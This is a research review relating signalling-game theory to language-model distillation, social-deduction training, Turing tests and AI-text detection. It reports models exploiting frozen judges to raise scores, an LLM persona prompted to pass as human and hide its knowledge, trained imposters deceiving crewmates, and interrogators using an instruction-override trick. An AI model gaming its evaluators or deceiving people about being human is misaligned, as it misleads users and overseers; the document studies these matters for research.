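For the 8-against-4 game, a single frozen copy of red isn't enough. Freezing red stops the changes that gave it away, so the experimenter should save copies at many points in training and test each one. Three tests would help to show whether red's network was too small or its training was at fault:

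| Test | Expected result if four units are too few | Expected result if training is at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new four-unit network directly on blue's fixed answer | It keeps making mistakes | It copies the answer |
| Repeat the game with smaller updates for red | Separating | Pooling |
| Train a new interrogator on each saved copy of red | It succeeds on nearly every copy | It fails on some copies |

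The experimenter should also vary the limits more widely. One grid could give each sender a length limit from 4 to 8, and another could give each sender 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. Running both grids with and without questions, and with a small and a large interrogator, makes 200 settings, or 6,000 runs at 30 seeds per setting. In theory, if both networks are large enough, the length grid should show separation in the ten cells where blue's limit is higher and pooling in the other fifteen. There is no such theoretical boundary for the second grid. If size matters because small networks cannot copy, separation should depend mainly on how many units red has and how complicated blue's messages are, not on the ratio of the two networks' sizes.

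### Language models trained to pass for another source

Leni and colleagues planned to continue with agents pre-trained in a language such as English, but they don't appear to have published a follow-up. The closest later experiments are in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to write like a larger "teacher".

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns distillation into a game much like the mimic game. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, corresponds to the target sender, and students with 3 to 14 billion parameters correspond to the mimic. A discriminator reads both models' answers to the same prompt and learns to give the teacher's a higher score. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike blue, the teacher doesn't learn, so it can't change its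 answers to stay distinguishable as the student gets better at imitating it.

In this game, Ye and colleagues first trained the interrogator (a discriminator) in advance and froze it. After about 300 steps, the student began exploiting the interrogator's flaws, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments) that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the interrogator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

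Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, used the same method and reported accuracy figures, which the mimic games lack. Over 748 updates in one run, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89.4% of the time on average. By the AUROC bound discussed earlier, this requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.54. An ideal interrogator that saw the prompt and only one answer could therefore have been right at least 77% of the time. So for most of the run the student was far from pooling with the teacher, even though it was rewarded for raising its discriminator score.

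The discriminator's accuracy also fell below 50% six times, once to 41%. A discriminator that had adapted to the current student would do no worse than chance, so at those moments it was lagging behind the student, as happens in cycles. Ma and colleagues steadied the discriminator by filling half of each training batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 updates. Average accuracy rose slightly to 90.3%, the minimum rose to 46%, and accuracy fell below chance only once. However, there were only two runs to compare, and they had different students as well as different discriminators. The method would still be worth trying in the mimic games, where it might keep red from returning to a trick that the interrogator had forgotten how to detect.

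Students can match the teacher's quality and still be easy to recognise. An automated judge scored Ye and colleagues' largest student slightly higher than the teacher on their main test set, 52.1 against 51.7. But the student's answers averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, so length alone would have helped an interrogator tell them apart.

Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the quality score of a 3-billion-parameter student from 48.9 to 47.8. This may be because a discriminator that easily recognises every imitation gives the student little information about which attempt came closest. Ye and colleagues don't report detection rates for the two discriminators, so it is unclear which was the better interrogator.

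They also ran a toy experiment on what a limited mimic copies. The teacher's outputs formed several peaks, while the student could produce only a single bell curve. Ordinary training on the teacher's outputs spread the student's outputs across all the peaks, but training against a discriminator concentrated them on the peaks the student could reach. A mimic like that can still be detected. Suppose a target sender uses two styles equally often, and the mimic reproduces one perfectly but never uses the other. An interrogator who sees the missing style can be certain that the sender is the target, and the best interrogator is right 75% of the time overall.

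Successful imitation causes a different problem. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic judged single answers from a model learning to match an expert. As the model got closer to the expert, the critic resorted to guessing, and its noisy feedback made training unstable. The paper addressed this with a critic that compared two answers and could declare a tie. Pooling in the mimic games might be unstable for the same reason. Once the interrogator is guessing, neither sender gets useful feedback, and their messages may diverge until the interrogator can tell them apart again.

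### Passing for a particular person

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write what a particular person would say next in a conversation. A much larger language model acted as the interrogator. It read the person's earlier messages, compared the real next message with the trained model's version, and rated from 1 to 7 which of the two the person had written. This judge did not learn during training. In preliminary experiments, the trained model learned to exploit the judge, which came to rate its messages as more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore gave no extra reward for ratings above 5. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar problem with an off-the-shelf judge of whether text sounds human, which led its developers to train their own.

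Wang and colleagues then asked people to pick the real message. The judges chose the trained model's version 57% of the time for chat conversations and 50% of the time for Reddit comments, with a margin of about five percentage points. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 49% and 41%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was generally better than the judges' majority vote at finding the real message, though the two were about equal on the fully trained model's chat messages. So the Reddit comments that looked like pooling when people judged them apparently still contained evidence that a better interrogator could use.

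### When the interrogator can ask questions

In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), the interrogator talks with the sender instead of reading a single message. The experiments used nine language models that were given instructions for the game but not trained to play it. Each model had to decide whether it was talking to a copy of itself or to a different model imitating it.

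A longer conversation provides more evidence, but it helps only interrogators strong enough to recognise that evidence. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude succeeded 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with three or more. With the roles reversed, Gemini's success rose from 20% with one turn to between 70% and 80% with three to five. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, hardly ever caught Gemini, however many turns it had.

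Mitropolsky and colleagues also let the imitator question a real copy of the target beforehand. After a single question, Gemini imitated Claude successfully every time in one set of tests. More questions didn't consistently help, and for some pairs of models, questioning the target first made the imitation worse, possibly because the imitator exaggerated features of the particular answers it had seen.

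### Games with a hidden player

The party game Who's the Spy has a mimic built into its rules. All players but one receive the same secret word, and the remaining player, the spy, receives a related one. Nobody knows who the spy is, and the players describe their words over two rounds before voting to identify the spy. *GIFT* (2026) uses this game to train a language model in randomly assigned roles, so the same network learns both to hide and to find the player who is hiding. In a mimic game, using one network for all the senders would remove differences in network size between them.

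Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates are both target senders and interrogators, since each tries to be believed and to find the imposter. After each message, the training program measured the total probability that the surviving crewmates assigned to the true imposter. Crewmates earned a reward for messages that raised this total, and the imposter earned one for messages that lowered it.

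In early versions, the crewmates sometimes learned to say nothing, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way in the first round of training, but the strategy would have failed against an imposter that also kept quiet. The 8-against-4 mimic game may have had the same weakness, since blue's fixed answer identified blue only as long as red failed to copy it. Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by stopping one crewmate from learning, so that the crewmates could no longer all adopt the same arbitrary convention.

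They then trained each side repeatedly against earlier versions of the other. At each stage they measured how well the crewmates did against an imposter trained specifically to beat them, a check that the mimic games lack. In three independent runs, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and they sometimes witness a murder, so these figures don't measure how often they identified the imposter from what players said. The imposters learned to copy the way crewmates talk and to accuse others, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

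## Experiments with people: laboratory signalling and Turing tests

In the 1990s economists began paying people to play signalling games, mainly to find out which of a game's many equilibria they would reach. In Turing tests, people act as interrogators and a machine imitates a human. Players in the laboratory games had dozens of rounds to learn about their opponents, but Turing test interrogators had only a few.

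### A firm that hides its costs

The most detailed laboratory results come from a market-entry game. *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (Cooper, Garvin and Kagel, 1997) adapted it from a model by Milgrom and Roberts. An established firm has high or low costs with equal probability and chooses an output from 1 to 7. A potential rival sees the output but not the costs, then decides whether to enter the market. Entry is profitable only against a high-cost firm. The low-cost firm is therefore the target sender, the high-cost firm is the mimic and the rival is the interrogator.

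The list below gives the firm's payoffs for the outputs that matter most. For each output, the first payoff applies if the rival enters and the second if it stays out.

| Output | High-cost firm | Low-cost firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 168 / 444 | 276 / 568 |
| 4 | 132 / 408 | 352 / 628 |
| 5 | 56 / 182 | 334 / 610 |
| 6 | −188 / −38 | 316 / 592 |

If firms ignored the rival's response, a high-cost firm would choose 2 and a low-cost firm would choose 4. A high-cost firm should never choose 6, because it would lose money even if the rival stayed out. A low-cost firm can therefore prove its type by choosing 6, which earns it 36 less than choosing 4.

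The experimenters ran two versions that differ only in the rival's payoffs. In the first, a rival should enter only if it is at least 78% sure that the firm has high costs. If both types choose 4, the rival stays out, so pooling can be an equilibrium. In the second version, a 17% chance of high costs is enough to justify entry. The rival would then enter if both types pooled, so the only pure-strategy equilibria are separating.

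Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, describe the procedure and report play round by round. Each session had 12 to 16 people, who usually played 36 rounds with changing opponents and swapped roles every six rounds. After each round, everyone saw every firm's output, the rival's response and the firm's true type, without names. Players in the mimic games see much the same information. The results below come from sessions with neutral wording, which called firms "A players" and rivals "B players".

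| Rival should enter if the chance of high costs is above | Behaviour | Rounds 1–12 | Rounds 13–24 | Rounds 25–36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78% | High-cost firms choosing 3 or more | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| 78% | Low-cost firms choosing 5 or more | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| 78% | Entry after an output of 3 or 4 | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| 17% | High-cost firms choosing 3 or more | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| 17% | Low-cost firms choosing 5 or more | 16% | 21% | 27% |
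| 17% | Entry after an output of 3 or 4 | 53% | 51% | 58% |

In both versions, most firms began with the output that suited their own costs, which revealed their type. Rivals soon entered much more often after low outputs than after medium ones. In the first 12 rounds of the first version, they entered 55% of the time after low outputs and 16% after medium ones. A high-cost firm earns more by raising its output from 2 to 4 once the gap between these rates exceeds 13 percentage points, so more and more high-cost firms imitated the low-cost ones.

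Play in the two versions then diverged. In the first, low-cost firms had no reason to leave output 4, and play moved slowly towards pooling there. In *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化*, a review of these experiments, Suehiro (末廣, 2007) counts about 48 rounds, including those in a second session for returning players, before two thirds of high-cost firms chose 4. In one session with returning players, no low-cost firm chose more than 4.

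In the second version, imitation made rivals suspicious of output 4, and low-cost firms began to raise their output. This also took a second session. In the last 12 of 72 rounds, low-cost firms chose 6 83% of the time, but only half of the high-cost firms had gone back to 2. Even so, if no high-cost firm chose 6, a rival that treated 6 as proof of low costs and any other output as a sign of high costs would have identified the type correctly about 91% of the time.

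People separated at first because they weren't thinking about the rival, then partly pooled, and separated again only when pooling no longer benefited them. An experimenter who stopped after 12 rounds would have reported that the types were mostly distinguishable in both versions. The final outcome depended on how much doubt the interrogator could tolerate before acting.

### A proof has to be recognised

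A message that only the target sender would want to send helps the interrogator only if the interrogator notices this. Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, tested this by raising the high-cost firm's payoffs at outputs 6 and 7 from negative to positive. At output 6 the firm now earned 38 or 162. Both were less than the 168 it could guarantee by choosing output 2, so the equilibria and the intuitive criterion's prediction stayed the same, but a rival could no longer spot the bad options by looking for negative payoffs.

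This change slowed separation. Cooper and Kagel report that in the last 12 rounds of a first session, low-cost firms chose 5 or more only 13% of the time, compared with about 30% under the original payoffs. With neutral wording, even returning players never chose 6 in their last 12 rounds. Low-cost firms that raised their output stopped at 5, which a high-cost firm might conceivably choose.

Natural wording helped players a little. When the instructions referred to an "existing firm" with high or low costs, high-cost firms in the first version began imitating sooner. In the first 12 rounds, 47% did so, against 29% with neutral wording, but by the last 12 rounds the difference had almost disappeared. Natural wording also raised the share of players who tried to separate at least once as a low-cost firm, from 45% to 61%. The sessions with natural wording displayed past results in colour and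 sorted by output, but a control treatment suggested that the display wasn't the cause.

Cooper and Kagel note that imitation is easier to discover, since the mimic can copy an output it sees working for others. The target sender has to try an output that hardly anyone uses and hope that rivals will understand it. Blue avoided this difficulty in the mimic game where it had the higher length limit, because untrained senders produce long messages by chance.

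### How well the intuitive criterion predicts behaviour

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, found that people tended to select the more refined equilibria in a series of games, including equilibria that pass tests somewhat stricter than the intuitive criterion. But Brandts and Holt (1992), in *An Experimental Test of Equilibrium Dominance in Signaling Games*, designed a game in which the intuitive criterion failed.

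Their games resemble Spence's. A worker has high ability with probability 2/3 and low ability with probability 1/3, and chooses whether to get an education. An employer sees the choice and offers a managerial job or a simple one. The employer prefers to give managerial jobs to high-ability workers and simple jobs to low-ability ones, but every worker prefers the managerial job. Each of the two main games has one equilibrium in which every worker gets an education and another in which none does, and only the first satisfies the criterion.

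According to Suehiro's review, in the first four rounds of the first game, all 40 high types got an education and 19 of 24 low types did not. Employers learned to give educated workers the managerial job. Low types then got an education too, and play settled on the equilibrium that the criterion selects.

Brandts and Holt changed the payoffs in the other game so that the opening moves would be reversed. A low type there earns 160 in a managerial job and 100 in a simple one if it has an education, and 190 or 10 if it doesn't. A worker who has no idea what the employer will do, and treats the two jobs as equally likely, expects 130 with an education and 100 without. High types have the opposite incentive. Two groups of 12 people played 12 rounds each, with these results:

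| | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who got an education | 31 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| Share of educated workers who were low types | 35% | 56% |
| Uneducated workers who got the managerial job | 35 of 41 | 49 of 56 |

Most high types started without an education, the low types followed them, and both ended up in the equilibrium that the criterion rules out. Under the criterion, employers in that equilibrium should assume that an educated worker is a high type, because a low type already earns 190 and could get at most 160 by getting an education. But the employers had seen which types got an education, and by the second half most educated workers were low types. An employer does better to give educated workers the simple job once more than half of them are low types.

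In both games, the mimics moved to whichever message the target senders had used at the start. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, found the same dependence on early play in other games. Changing the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria altered the path of play and could lead people to the less refined equilibrium. They argue that a theory of which equilibrium people reach should start from how people adjust.

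Suehiro objects that this doesn't refute the criterion on its own terms. The criterion tests whether an established equilibrium would survive if players reasoned about a message that nobody sends. In the experiment, employers' beliefs about educated workers came from earlier rounds, when workers did send that message. The objection is correct in theory, but it also limits where the criterion applies. An interrogator trained on labelled messages is like these employers, since its reaction to a rare message depends on who sent it in the past.

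The criterion can also predict poorly when separation makes people worse off. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms could burn money to signal the value of their investments to potential investors. The criterion's underlying principle often predicted poorly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mostly on what firms had done before.

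People don't always need long experience to play strategically. Suehiro also describes a 2007 experiment by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund in which a leader knows whether a public project has low, medium or high value and decides whether to contribute. A follower sees that decision and then decides whether to contribute too. The follower would want to contribute to a high-value project but not to a medium-value one, so a leader with a medium-value project gains by contributing as if its value were high. Leaders did this 75% of the time, both overall and in the first round. Followers contributed after 81% of the leaders' contributions, and contributing was their best reply given that they couldn't tell medium-value projects from high-value ones. The game had only two choices and one equilibrium, so people could apparently work out the imitation in advance.

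### Language models as senders

Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory, so they might play strategically without practice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, in which the sender knows a number and wants the receiver to choose a number that exceeds it by a fixed bias.

Here the true number can take any value between 0 and 1, so full revelation isn't an equilibrium for any positive bias. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the number. The models revealed far more. In the table, 0 means that messages reveal nothing about the number, and 1 means that they reveal it to within a twentieth of the range.

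| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, along with four less capable ones. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the message format in 16% of its replies. As senders, the models usually announced the true number plus the bias. A receiver who has seen enough of these messages subtracts the bias, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Against such a receiver, a sender could get almost exactly the action it wants by adding the bias twice, until the receiver noticed.

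Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference. But when told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four stronger models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the weaker ones almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can play the equilibrium but don't unless prompted.

People in the laboratory also tend to reveal more than equilibrium predicts in this game, and they reveal less as interests diverge. At small biases, however, the simple learning programs in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations settled on less informative play than equilibrium allowed. One likely reason the language models revealed more is that they answered each question once and never saw what the receiver did, whereas the programs learned from their payoffs over many rounds. The language models might therefore reveal less if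 they were trained on the game's rewards.

The study also shows that a parsing error can make informative messages look like pooling. When GPT-5.5 received the hint at a bias of 0.01, it stated the boundaries of the equilibrium intervals to six decimals in 80% of its messages. The original analysis program read only the first number in each message, so it confused interval labels with interval boundaries and estimated the information at 0.17. A corrected program found 0.54, close to the equilibrium value.

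### The three-party Turing test

In Turing's game, the human witness is the target sender and the machine is the mimic. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The machines' replies came with delays that imitated reading and typing, so speed didn't give them away. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

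The machines were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two prompts. The plain prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with background such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, knows little about the world and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

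The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

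The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73% without any change to the network, so its choice of style had held it back, rather than an inability to write like a person. GPT-4o played only with the plain prompt, so its 21% should be compared with GPT-4.5's 36%. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these figures provide little evidence of how often people could identify them.

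Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models on earlier interrogators, so the mimic had already adapted to human judges. The judges had hardly any chance to adapt to it, because each participant was the interrogator in four games and met the GPT-4.5 persona in only one. People in the entry game needed dozens of rounds to respond fully to imitation, so a single encounter tests interrogators' prior beliefs rather than where play would settle.

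### Fooled interrogators and informative messages

Interrogators chose the GPT-4.5 persona as the human in 73% of games, so it was not pooling with the human witnesses. If the two had written in exactly the same way, interrogators would have chosen each half the time. The conversations contained evidence of which witness was the machine, but interrogators misread it, and reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of games. By the AUROC bound discussed earlier, the average total variation distance between human and machine conversations must have been at least 0.26.

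An overall rate near 50% can also hide differences between groups of interrogators. LLaMa's 56% with the persona combines undergraduates, who chose it slightly less than half the time, with Prolific workers, who chose it almost two thirds of the time. The undergraduates' rate is compatible with guessing, but the Prolific workers' rate is too high for that, which again means that they had noticed a real difference and misjudged it.

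These mistakes probably came from outdated ideas of what a machine sounds like. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite. The persona's short, casual and rather dull replies take advantage of the same expectation. If interrogators learned that the terse teenager was usually the machine, they could use that style to identify it, and the machine would then need a new one.

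Undergraduates identified the human more often than Prolific workers did against all six machines, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could draw on shared knowledge, such as campus slang or places to eat. If so, there were messages that only the target sender could easily produce, although the experimenters had given the models the current course schedule to reduce this advantage. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

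### Which questions worked

Most interrogators made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games and about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had imagined would be central. The most accurate interrogators were the few who said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or who tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches.

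This fits the theory that a good question draws different answers from the two types. A person and a language model can both describe an ordinary day, since the model was trained on millions of such descriptions. The prompt is less likely to have prepared the model for an absurd remark. However, interrogators chose their own questions, so those who tried unusual ones may have been better judges. Assigning questions at random would separate the two explanations.

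Interrogators most often gave language style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%) as reasons for their verdicts, but verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. A current model has to hide how much it knows about almost everything, much as Turing's machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic, and the persona prompt included instructions to do so.

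Asking questions seems to help even when the questions aren't very good. Rathi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to new human judges and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both the people and the models were less accurate than the original interrogators, and their accuracy was below chance overall. They read the same words as the interrogators, whose advantage must therefore come partly from knowing what they wanted to find out or from being able to follow up a suspicion. This result is worrying because reading a finished conversation is more common online than questioning a participant.

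### Whether more time helps

In theory, longer conversations should help an interrogator because small differences add up. The persona reduces this advantage by keeping replies to a few words, so a game of eight messages may give the interrogator only a couple of dozen words to judge.

In *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, Temtsin and colleagues (2025) ran a three-party test with no time limit, and the machine misled only one participant. A weaker model and a less effective prompt, rather than the extra time, could explain most of the gap between this result and Jones and Bergen's. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than any of the language models in Jones and Bergen's study. In that study, interrogators had five minutes and identified the human in 79% of games against GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Jones and Bergen also note that other three-party tests of older language models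 had detection rates above 90%.

Evidence from longer games with newer models suggests that extra time may not help interrogators. According to secondary accounts of the version that PNAS published in May 2026, interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of 15-minute games. If that figure is right, people did no better than chance even with three times as much time. The fall from 73% to 59% does not show that time helped, because the model changed too. In Mitropolsky and colleagues' games between language models, extra turns helped strong interrogators but not weak ones, which suggests one reason why time might not matter much here.

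Financial incentives could also matter. Players in the entry game earned more when they judged their opponents correctly, whereas Jones and Bergen leave the effects of incentives, longer tests and expert judges to future work.

To measure the effect of time properly, an experimenter would randomly assign games to be short or long, using the same model and prompt in both. If the true rates were 73% and 63%, the experimenter would need about 340 games of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jones and Bergen's study included 254 games with the GPT-4.5 persona in total.

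## Field evidence: machine-written text, job applications and model identity

Experimenters assign the types and can check every verdict, but outside the laboratory the receiver may never find out whether it was right. A teacher who accepts an essay rarely learns for certain who wrote it, and a customer who pays for answers from a particular language model can't see which model produced them. Field studies therefore start from texts of known origin or look for indirect evidence, such as whom employers hire.

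### Detecting machine-written text

A student who writes an essay unaided is the target sender, and a student who hands in a machine's essay is the mimic. Imitation takes the mimic almost no effort, and much less than honest writing would. This reverses Spence's condition, so effort can't separate the types, and the interrogator has to look for differences in the text itself.

These differences are large when nobody tries to hide them. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four language models: GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives results for two commercial detectors. A false positive is a human passage that the detector flags as machine-written, and a miss is a machine passage that it doesn't flag. The miss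 rates are averages over the four models.

| Passages | Average words (human) | Pangram: false positives | Pangram: misses | GPTZero: false positives | GPTZero: misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
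| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Passages under 50 words | – | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Both detectors do worse on short passages, as the theory of sample size predicts. Genre changes along with length in most of these rows, though, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. Wu and colleagues use the easier task of classifying long texts to guide the training of a detector for shorter ones.

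The figures also make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off for each detector and genre that worked best on these same passages, which an ordinary user couldn't do. With a cut-off of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine passages, depending on the model. The results for a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, depended much more on the tuning. With tuned cut-offs it missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it missed 37% of them overall.

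The fourth detector, an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output, flagged at least 31% of the human passages in every genre, even with tuned cut-offs. An interrogator evidently has to keep training on current mimics.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Of 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple request, each detector missed at most 1% of the passages. When the same models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%, and for scientific writing between 24% and 29%. The very low miss rates therefore apply to text written without imitating an author. Scientific writing may be harder to classify because its conventions make authors write more alike.

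### Writers who resemble the mimic

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups of writers. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays passed every detector.

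Part of the explanation was perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, so several early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of a machine. But people writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary, which also lowers perplexity, so a low score could have more than one cause.

The 61.3% figure describes detectors from 2023, and even then the problem depended on how developers built them. Schnell also describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues developed specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test. These separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. But *Who Writes What* (2025) found that writers' language proficiency and language environment still consistently affected detectors' accuracy. Epoch AI's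 results don't settle whether detectors still disadvantage non-native writers, because its human passages came from well-known writers.

### Why a good detector can make mostly false accusations

Even if a detector has the same error rates for all writers, the probability that a flagged essay came from a machine depends, by Bayes' rule, on both those rates and how common machine-written essays are.

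Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and passes 95% of human ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written. The detector flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays, but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. If half of the essays are machine-written, it flags 4,750 machine-written essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of the flagged essays are machine-written.

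In the first case, a teacher who ignored the detector and assumed that people wrote every essay would be right 99% of the time, while one who followed it would be right 95% of the time. A flag still raises the probability that a machine wrote the essay from 1% to 16%, but that isn't enough to justify an accusation.

For 95% of accusations to be correct when 1% of essays are machine-written, the same detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Establishing such a low rate takes a large test. Even if an evaluator found no false positives at all, it would need about 6,000 independent human passages to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. Zero false positives in 495 passages, the best result in Epoch AI's test, is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%. At that rate, even a detector that caught 99% of machine essays would be right in only about 63% of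 its accusations. (The real uncertainty is larger, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author.)

The base rate also depends on the detector. If the risk of getting caught reduced the share of machine-written essays from half to a tenth, the share of correct accusations in Schnell's example would fall from 95% to 68%. A school that deters cheating should therefore trust each flag less.

Schnell adds that a score such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model output or the share of sentences that look machine-written, rather than a probability. Even if it is a probability, it depends on the mix of texts the developers used to calibrate the detector, which may differ greatly from the mix in a particular classroom.

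### Watermarks

A model's developer can make its text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but that someone with the key can find. In one common design, the key determines how the vocabulary is split into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. The split changes from word to word, so no word becomes conspicuously frequent. A checker with the key counts how many words came from the favoured halves.

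Suppose ordinary text contains 50% favoured words and watermarked text 60%. The mimic and the target sender wrote ones at these rates in the earlier statistical example, so the same mathematics applies. The checker might flag a text only if its count of favoured words is at least four standard deviations above half the total, which happens for about one ordinary text in 30,000.

| Words in the text | Favoured words needed for a flag | Expected number in watermarked text | Watermarked texts caught |
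| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 70 | 60 | about 2% |
| 400 | 240 | 240 | about half |
| 900 | 510 | 540 | about 98% |

The expected surplus of favoured words grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. A watermark that is too weak to detect in a short message can therefore be detected reliably in a long essay.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) surveys this research and describes watermarking as a way to create a difference between human and machine text that might not otherwise exist. Later edits can weaken the watermark, but the survey cites evidence that a checker with enough text can still find it. If the surplus of words favoured by the watermark fell from ten percentage points to five, the checker would need about four times as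 many words.

In signalling terms, a watermark is a separating signal from the model's maker. A student who hands in watermarked text would rather not send that signal, and a person writing without the key is very unlikely to produce it by chance. But a missing watermark proves little, because not every model adds one.

### Cover letters after writing became cheap

An employer can infer more from a written job application than its content, because writing one takes time. On the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, workers apply for a job with a price and a short written proposal. A worker who can do the job well is the target sender, and a less able worker is the mimic. Before language models, the mimic had to spend time reading the job post and writing a proposal that fitted it, but now a machine can do both.

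Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job post. Near-copies of the worker's other proposals got no credit for fit. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application.

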